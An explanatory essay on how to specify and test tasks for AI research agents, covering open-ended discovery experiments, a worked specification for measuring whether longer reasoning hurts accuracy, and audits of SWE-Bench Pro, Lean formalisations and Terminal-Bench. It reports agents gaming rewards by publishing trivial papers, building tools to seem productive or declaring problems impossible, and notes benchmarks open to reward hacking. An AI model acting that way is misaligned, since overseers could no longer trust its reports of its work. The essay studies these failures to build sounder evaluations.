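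Agents have had less impressive results when allowed to choose the problem themselves. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an agent told to find an open problem with a best-known result that a program could check, and to improve on that result. The agent spent under two hours and $9.86 and found nothing new. It had chosen a problem on which other agents had raised the public record from 216 to 223 in five weeks. Without an audit step, it would have announced a rediscovered public solution as an improvement on an outdated record of 215.

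Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, had an agent look for questions by applying recent technologies to problems in other fields. The agent then screened its candidates and asked a different model to criticise them. All five runs produced a finished paper, which AI reviewers rated at or near the level of a conference workshop. The reviewers read only the papers, so their ratings are weak evidence that the questions were worth asking. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, gave groups of agents only a topic and told them to make useful progress. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, drafts and formal proofs in five areas of theory, which the two researchers would need months to review. In a sixth area, which needed a laboratory, the agents could only propose experiments.

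### When every test is slow

Biomedicine has nothing like a proof checker. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik and colleagues (2026) contrast biomedicine with mathematics and program search, where a system can generate huge numbers of candidates because checking each one takes almost no resources. In biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

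Suppose that 1 in 100 of an agent's hypotheses about a disease is true. An experiment gives a positive result for 80% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones, so a positive result multiplies the odds by 0.80 / 0.05 = 16:

| Positive results in a row | Odds that the hypothesis is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 16 to 99 | 14% |
| 2 | 256 to 99 | 72% |
| 3 | 4,096 to 99 | 98% |

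If each experiment takes three months and they must run one after another, the agent needs nine months to reach the level of confidence in the last row. This assumes the experiments are independent, which they aren't if they share a flawed method. A Lean check gives a more certain result almost immediately.

Slow tests make the choice of what to test far more important. A mathematical agent can try 4,000 problems and fail on most of them, but a laboratory can't. Zitnik and colleagues therefore expect scientists to choose the experiments and AI to keep comparing the hypotheses with the results as they accumulate. They also note that laboratories have already confirmed several findings by AI systems, so discovery in the field is possible, and the obstacle is the speed and quality of feedback. But a developer training an agent on such feedback would get very few ratings per year.

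### A research community without a score

Two recent experiments gave agents looser goals. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) adapted the Station to questions with no metric. Six agents, running on models from three companies, chose directions, ran experiments and published papers for one another, without internet access or human help. The team took three questions from recent conference papers, withheld the findings from the agents, and divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 parts. A part counted as recovered only if the agents' final report stated it and gave evidence for it.

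The Station recovered 62.7% of the parts on average. Codex with multiple agents recovered 15.4%, and AI Scientist-v2, with three different models, recovered between 14.4% and 20.6%. The averages conceal a consistent weakness:

| Question | Best-recovered group of findings | Worst-recovered group | All findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an AI that plays a box-pushing game make plans? | It represents future moves (99.1%) | Editing these representations changes its plan (60.5%) | 75.8% |
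| Do a language model's outputs have a simple underlying structure? | The structure exists (100%) | It can be used to predict or generate text (18.5%) | 70.4% |
| How do simple networks remember past inputs? | Gradual forgetting in linear networks (60.5%) | Abrupt forgetting in nonlinear ones (7.4%) | 41.9% |

The agents were good at establishing that a phenomenon existed and much worse at building on it. Du and Chung attribute this partly to the streetlight effect, the tendency to look where looking is easy. On the memory question, agents often tried to improve the networks' performance, which they could measure, instead of explaining how the networks forget, even though nobody had given them a score to raise. Ha (2026), in *The Agentic Scientist*, similarly finds that autonomous agents consider too narrow a range of ideas and settle for small, short-sighted improvements.

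To counter this, Du and Chung added a supervising agent that made the others stick to a direction for at least 60 rounds, and regular sessions in which agents reviewed their work as an outside expert would. Without these two additions, recovery on the planning question fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. Longer runs helped much less. The Station recovered 61.2% of the findings across the three questions in the first 100 of its 300 rounds, and the last 200 added almost nothing.

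The score misses any good discovery that wasn't in the original paper, so the team asked one of the planning paper's authors to rate 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond that paper. Three quarters got 1 or 2 out of 5 because they focused on details that would reveal little about the main question. These ratings look like the tacit judgment Polanyi had in mind, but they are the opinion of one person, who already had an answer to the question.

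One of the prompts for the review sessions says that Station agents have often pursued shallow rewards, such as publishing trivial papers, building endless diagnostic tools to seem productive, and declaring a problem impossible so that the work would be finished. Removing the score therefore doesn't remove the temptation to hack rewards, because agents can still try to look productive. The paper doesn't measure how often agents hacked their rewards.

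Two further tasks had no original paper. In one, agents studied how a model can pass on a preference, such as a liking for cats, to a student model through training data containing only numbers. They found that the effect was strongest when training could change a moderate amount of the student model, and human researchers published a matching result at about the same time. Later work showed that this pattern disappears with better-tuned training and enough data, so the agents and the people may have made the same mistake. The agents also found that restricting training to the early layers restored the effect where it had failed. This result seems to be new, and it held for all five animals the team tested.

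In the other task, agents reduced visual errors in a model that describes images, raising its score from 28 to 35 out of 40. On 1,000 new examples, the same change improved that model by only 0.8 percentage points, though it improved another model by 12.7 points. The agents made progress without a metric from people, but people still chose the subjects, prepared the models and suggested general directions.

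### 936 studies and few new ideas

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the second, much larger experiment, in which agents from 35 laboratories shared a preprint server for twelve weeks and wrote 936 studies with code and data. People set the topics, hardware and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Most studies examined small language models, so that other agents could check the results by running the code.

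The checking worked well. The agents kept a record that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to output files, and their audits reproduced every claim they tested. Negative results were common, and only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. But the agents had to run code to check claims reliably. Referees that read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, then raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. When an agent turned 276 referee criticisms into programs and ran them on the data, 77 of the 156 major criticisms overturned the study's main conclusion.

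The agents were worse at interpreting their results. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that no effect existed.

New ideas were even rarer in the agents' studies. The researchers compared 125 of the agents' studies on continual learning (training models on new material without losing old skills) with 166 papers on the subject from leading conferences. Among the human papers, 90% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. Similarly, 76% of the human papers included a fix that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 11% of the agents' studies. The agents mostly diagnosed problems in test set-ups they had built themselves.

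This comparison favours people, because leading conferences select for novelty and the agents' studies were not selected that way. Suppose the conferences accepted a quarter of submissions. If none of the rejected papers had introduced anything new, the share of all submissions that did would be 0.25 × 90%, or about 23%, close to the agents' 20%. That assumption is extreme, since most rejected papers also propose something new, but the true gap is probably smaller than the one between 90% and 20%.

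A second comparison, with 202 human preprints that had not gone through this selection, found a novelty gap of only 0.39 points on a ten-point scale. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) also reports that the agents' work was more rigorous but less novel. But language models, which are poor judges of novelty, gave these ratings from the text alone. Both comparisons found the agents' work less novel, though they differed on the size of the gap.

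In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores clustered around an early leader instead of exploring, which closely fits Stanley and Lehman's argument. Hiding intermediate scores from agents would be a simple way to encourage variety, and evaluators could still use the scores at the end.

### Who makes the directional decisions?

Some developers report that people already make few of the choices in their own AI research. In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic published a report on AI systems that help build their successors. According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that Claude produces more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Scientific American adds that Anthropic sees the human role shrinking at every step of building AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* summarises Anthropic as saying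 that people are responsible for only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions.

If the figure is right, Anthropic's staff trust the model with most decisions about what to do next, which is more freedom than any fixed-plan benchmark allows. But the few decisions people keep could still make up most of the specification. In a project with 50 decisions about direction, for example, people might make only three, or 6%, but those three could be which question to study, how to measure success and when to stop. The figure also comes from a company describing its own product, in a field where code and training runs give quick feedback. According to The Decoder, Anthropic claims only that Claude can handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, which is roughly what Kuhn called puzzle solving.

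A short prompt can also be enough when people have already made most of the decisions a longer one would have to contain. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had carried out the post-training of a smaller model, Luna, from a "fairly under-specified prompt". Jason Liu of OpenAI later explained that most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own post-training, and that Sol's task was to adapt it and run the job. He estimated that this saved two researchers about two weeks of extra work.

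## How is a specification written and tested, step by step?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps usually help. But the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a common pattern in which accuracy rises with the length of the reasoning, peaks and then falls. "Find out when longer reasoning makes a language model less accurate" is therefore a reasonable goal for a research agent, but it is too vague to check. An agent could meet it by finding a single question that a model got wrong after a lot of reasoning.

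### Turning the goal into claims

The word "longer" is the hardest to define. An agent that compares short and long answers will probably find more errors in the long ones, because hard questions produce both long reasoning and mistakes. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) varied length in two ways. They asked the model to use a larger or smaller token budget, and they separately collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length, so that difficulty stayed the same. On simple counting questions with five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as its natural reasoning got longer, but showed no such fall when the researchers set the budget.

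Ranking answers by length doesn't show that length caused the errors, since a model that has already made a mistake may write more while correcting it. Assigning the length is safer. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) set a length budget, add the word "Wait" whenever the model starts to finish early, and cut it off when it reaches the budget. The added word may itself prompt the model to reconsider a correct answer, so a specification that uses this method tests only forced reasoning.

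"When" has to become a condition that someone can test. Gema and colleagues found no loss of accuracy on standard arithmetic tests, but they did find one on questions with irrelevant material. For example, a question might mention an apple and an orange, add some statements about probability, and ask how many fruits there are. This suggests three claims, any of which could be false:

1. On counting questions with five irrelevant statements, a named model is less accurate with 8,000 tokens of reasoning than with 1,000.
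2. The loss is larger than on counting questions without irrelevant statements.
3. Most of the errors at 8,000 tokens come from using the irrelevant statements.

A program can check the first two claims by comparing answers with a key. For the third, somebody has to read the reasoning.

### How many runs are enough?

Small differences in accuracy are easy to over-interpret. Zhou and colleagues tested a version of DeepSeek R1 on 60 competition problems and report that accuracy peaked at 55.8% with 12,000 tokens and fell to 54.9% with 16,000. The drop of 0.9 points is about half a problem. Their 95% confidence interval for the drop excludes zero, but their count of changed answers doesn't match it. From 12,000 tokens onwards, they count 79 changes from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right, which would be a net loss of 55 correct answers out of 60. An agent should therefore be required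 to store every answer so that others can recount them.

The specification also needs a smallest loss worth detecting. Gema and colleagues treated changes of less than 2 percentage points as flat, and the same threshold works here. Suppose that one run consists of 225 newly generated questions and the model gets about 90% right. Chance alone then gives the run's accuracy a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 225) = 0.02, or 2 points. The number of runs needed in each condition is approximately:

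n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × (σ / δ)²

σ is the standard deviation between runs, and δ is the difference to detect. The value z₁ = 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of reporting a difference, in either direction, when there is none. The value z₂ = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ (80% power). When δ equals σ, as it does here, n = 2 × 2.8² = 15.7, or 16 runs. Detecting a loss of 1 point would take 63 runs.

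Three runs per condition would have only about a 23% chance of detecting the 2-point loss. Gema and colleagues also used three runs, but each covered 2,500 questions. At 90% accuracy, a run of that size has a standard deviation of only about 0.6 points, so two runs would have been enough to detect a 2-point change.

The second claim compares two losses, each with its own random error. This doubles the variance, so detecting a 2-point difference between the losses takes 32 runs per condition.

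### The finished specification

There are four conditions, because the agent tests both budgets with and without irrelevant statements.

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Starting materials | One open-weight model and a program that generates questions with known answers |
| Deliverable | All questions, reasoning and answers, the code, and a short report with a verdict on each claim |
| Permitted actions | Writing and running the experiment, without changing the questions, the answer key or the way of forcing length |
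| Budget | 32 runs of 225 questions in each condition, or about 130 million tokens of reasoning, with no extra runs |
| Check | A scorer out of the agent's reach recalculates the results from the stored answers, and evaluators repeat some of the runs |
| Scoring rule | One point for each verdict on claims 1 and 2 that follows from the data, whether positive or negative |
| Left to experts | Claim 3, and whether the finding matters |

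For claim 1, the agent calculates a 95% confidence interval for the loss of accuracy. An interval entirely above zero supports the claim. If the interval reaches zero or below but stays under 2 points, the agent reports a negative result, meaning any loss is too small to matter here. An interval that contains both zero and 2 is inconclusive. With 32 runs the interval is about 2 points wide, so inconclusive results should be rare. Claim 2 uses the same rule for the difference between the two losses. Because the number of runs is fixed, the agent can't report only the luckiest ones.

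For claim 3, two experts separately read 100 of the wrong answers and mark whether an irrelevant statement led to each error. Evaluators report these judgments beside the score but don't count them toward it.

Narrowing the question discarded most of it. The finished task covers one model, one kind of question and one proposed cause. It tests only two token budgets, so it can't find a peak between them. Zhou and colleagues found that models did best at about 1,500 tokens on easy problems and about 8,000 on the hardest. The task also leaves out other causes. For example, Gema and colleagues found that longer reasoning led some models to rely on plausible but misleading information when predicting students' grades.

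Accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change. If longer reasoning corrects ten answers and spoils ten others, the specification records a negative result. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, made models answer after every step and counted how often they reached the right answer and then changed to a wrong one. Stopping each model at its first right answer would have raised accuracy by almost 10 points on average, but doing so requires already knowing the answer.

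An agent that noticed a more interesting condition would get no credit for it. One remedy is to let the agent explore freely and propose its own claims, then test those claims on new questions using an analysis fixed in advance.

### Preregistration and ReplicatorBench

Many human researchers already fix their analyses this way by preregistering them, which means recording their hypotheses, data and planned analysis before they see the results. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and agrees in advance to publish the study whatever the results, if the researchers follow the plan. Both practices make it harder to try several analyses and report only the one that worked. A registered report also rewards a sound negative result, as the scoring rule above does. But researchers who find a flaw halfway through can depart from a preregistration and explain why, whereas a scorer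 applies its rule even if the rule is bad.

The Center for Open Science, which promotes preregistration, helped build a benchmark that requires agents to preregister their analyses. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) uses 39 claims from the social and behavioural sciences that human teams had already retested on new data. Twenty of the claims replicated. The agent has to look for suitable new data, write a preregistration with 30 graded entries, run the analysis and give a verdict. To replicate, an effect must be statistically significant at the 5% level and follow the same pattern as the original.

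GPT-5, the best of the four models tested, agreed with the human verdict on 30 of the 39 claims (76.9%). Always answering "criteria met" would have been right on 20. All four models are now old, but their results show why the stages need separate scores. GPT-5 scored 95 out of 100 for carrying out the analysis but found all the required data for only 3 of the 19 studies whose data were online. The benchmark supplies the data for the later stages, so a failed search doesn't affect them.

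Because ReplicatorBench compares the agent's plan with the human team's, it is biased towards the original method, as other rubrics are. Agents could also examine the new data before writing their plans, which would defeat much of the purpose of a human preregistration. The fixed criterion for success limits this problem, but an agent could still choose its variables after seeing the data. In the reasoning experiment, evaluators can prevent this by generating the final questions only after the agent has submitted its code.

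A fixed plan also can't show whether another reasonable analysis would have given a different answer. The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* describes a follow-up, now in development, that tests how agents handle the choice between reasonable analyses.

### Trying to break the specification

A specification needs its own tests before anyone uses it to judge an agent. An expert who didn't write it should solve the task by hand, using only what the agent will receive. Bercovich (2026), in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, warns that reference solutions that reach the answer without investigating may rely on knowledge the instructions leave out. He also recommends reading the records of failed attempts to find out whether the task was hard or unfair. Some tests he reviewed checked for a particular software library that the task didn't ask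 for.

For the reasoning experiment, the team can also replace the language model with a simple program that gets a set share of answers wrong. The analysis should nearly always report a loss when the program is 2 points less accurate in the long condition, and only about once in 40 trials when it is equally accurate in both conditions.

The next step is to score an agent that does nothing. Abundant AI's *Task Criteria* requires this check because a test that passes without a solution would give every agent full marks. This specification accepts negative results, so an agent could write "no loss found" without running anything. The scorer must therefore give no credit for a verdict without stored answers.

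An agent that is not allowed to query the model should also get no points. It could guess the likely verdicts from published studies, or from the goal itself, which presupposes that longer reasoning sometimes hurts. If it earns points, the scorer has accepted invented answers.

A second expert should grade the same reasoning for claim 3. If the two experts often disagree about whether an irrelevant statement caused an error, either the instructions need clearer examples or the claim isn't ready to be tested.

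The last test is a search for shortcuts. Bercovich suggests telling an agent to cheat and seeing which tasks it can pass. He cites an audit of five public benchmarks in which more than 15% of the tasks were open to reward hacking. Shortcuts can also distort the experiment when nobody is cheating. In the counting questions that Gema and colleagues used, the right answer is always 2, so a model that guessed 2 whenever its reasoning was cut off would look accurate without counting. This could make short reasoning seem better than it is, so the question generator should vary the answer.

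### The SWE-Bench Pro audit

Developers can rely on a benchmark for months before anyone finds such faults. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of programming tasks, to replace an older set whose solutions had leaked into training data. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation and estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken.

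The audit began with an automated filter, which examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken. Separately, five software engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken.

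OpenAI sorted the faults into four main types:

- Tests that demand details the instructions never mention, so that working solutions fail.
- Instructions that leave out a requirement that the tests enforce.
- Tests that check too little, so that incomplete solutions pass.
- Instructions that point towards the wrong behaviour.

The engineers identified tests that check too little as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agent-assisted review did so for 4.1%.

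Faults of this kind can raise scores as well as lower them. The best models' pass rate had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would score only 70%, so a model at 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests and copying could each explain some of these passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

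The 30% estimate is uncertain because the engineers saw only the tasks that the filter had flagged, so they could have missed faults among the other 445. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes a separate audit of the whole set, which classed 15–24% of the tasks as unsolvable. "Unsolvable" is narrower than "broken" because it excludes tasks that are too easy to pass.

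### Proofs of the wrong statement

Tasks in formal mathematics can be misstated too. In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a version of Erdős Problem 124 in Lean. In the Lean Zulip thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for someone to confirm the formal statement before people got excited. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, replied that the proof was correct but that Erdős had asked two versions of the question. Aristotle had proved the easier one, and its proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder one in the original paper.

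Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao explaining that Erdős had left out a key condition, which made the problem follow from a known result. Nobody had noticed this until the AI solved the problem. Neither Lean nor the basic idea of the translation was at fault.

A vague question can cause similar confusion. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how Kevin Barreto announced a proof by Aristotle in January 2026, when the website's wording of the problem allowed more than one reading. The proof settled one reading, but it wasn't clear whether Erdős had meant that one. Mathematicians now consider the problem fully resolved.

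*Formal Conjectures* (2026) is a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean. Its maintainers have corrected 291 that didn't match their intended meaning. At least 83% of these errors arose in translating an accurate informal statement into Lean. Others began in the source, which some attempts at translation have improved. For example, Problem 978 turned out to need several extra conditions.

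The collection uses AI provers to test its statements as well as solve them, because an unexpected proof or disproof often reveals a mistake in the wording. More than a third of its entries are simple supporting statements, many of which test whether the definitions behave as expected. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), one of the researchers checked every machine-written statement against the original problem. *OEIS Open* (2026) reduces the risk of misstating a problem by using conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, which need few specialised definitions.

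### Building tasks from scientists' own work

Terminal-Bench-Science applies many of these tests to tasks that researchers propose from their own work. In one task, the agent has to sort 40 lakes on the Greenland ice sheet by how they drained, using satellite images and an expert's written labelling rules. Those rules turn part of the expert's judgment into something an agent can follow and a program can score.

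A contributor first submits a proposal, and reviewers decide whether it describes realistic work with a result that a program can verify. After the contributor builds the task, specialists in the field check the science and technical reviewers check the tests. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science*, trial runs then test the task with a reference solution, leading models and an agent that tries to cheat. Reviewers approved 464 of 920 proposals and contributors built 386, but the first release, in August 2026, included only 70 tasks. Terminal-Bench attributes the small number to the difficulty of finding tasks that are interesting, hard for current agents and specified well enough to grade.

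Claude Opus 5 had the highest score at launch, 30.0%. By late October, GPT-6 Astra had reached 68.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 63.3%. The leaderboard gives GPT-6 Astra a margin of 3.2 points, which matches one standard error for 210 independent attempts, three at each task. By that measure, its 4.8-point lead over Opus 5.5 could easily be chance, but the rise from 30.0% is too large to be explained that way.

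Part of the rise may come from how the reviewers chose the tasks. They rejected tasks that the summer's leading models already solved easily, which lowered those models' scores in particular. A later model with different strengths would score higher than they did even if it were no better overall. Selection is unlikely to explain most of a 38-point rise, though, and GPT-6 Astra did well in every field, from 58.8% in the physical sciences to 80.4% in mathematics.

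### When to revise or retire a specification

A benchmark whose top score more than doubles in two or three months needs regular maintenance. Terminal-Bench, the parent project, removes a task as "saturated" when every latest-generation model in every family solves it five times out of five. For version 4.0, the team removed two tasks for this reason, two because their solutions had become public, two because models refused to do them, and two because of unresolved quality or compatibility problems. It also repaired 19 others.

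Terminal-Bench uses version numbers to show how each change affects existing scores. If the team changes the instructions, data or resources, agents must run the tasks again. If only the scorer changes, the team can regrade the stored submissions, and if only the documentation changes, the old scores remain valid. In the reasoning experiment, varying the correct answer would require new runs, while correcting a scorer that rejected "two" because it expected "2" would require only regrading.

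Scores from different versions aren't directly comparable. Suppose a model solves 64 of 100 tasks and the team then removes ten that every model solves. The model's score falls from 64% to 60% (54 of 90), although its abilities haven't changed. Revisions made after the results are known can also favour a preferred model or conclusion, so evaluators should publish the reason for each change and keep the old scores available.

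A task is worth revising when its wording, tests or resources are at fault but its question is still worth asking. It is better to replace the task if the answers have leaked or every model passes. The reasoning specification would also need replacing if developers stopped letting users control how long a model reasons. A clear negative result does not justify repeatedly rewriting the specification until longer reasoning appears to hurt. Anyone who still suspects a loss under other conditions should write a new claim and test it on new questions.
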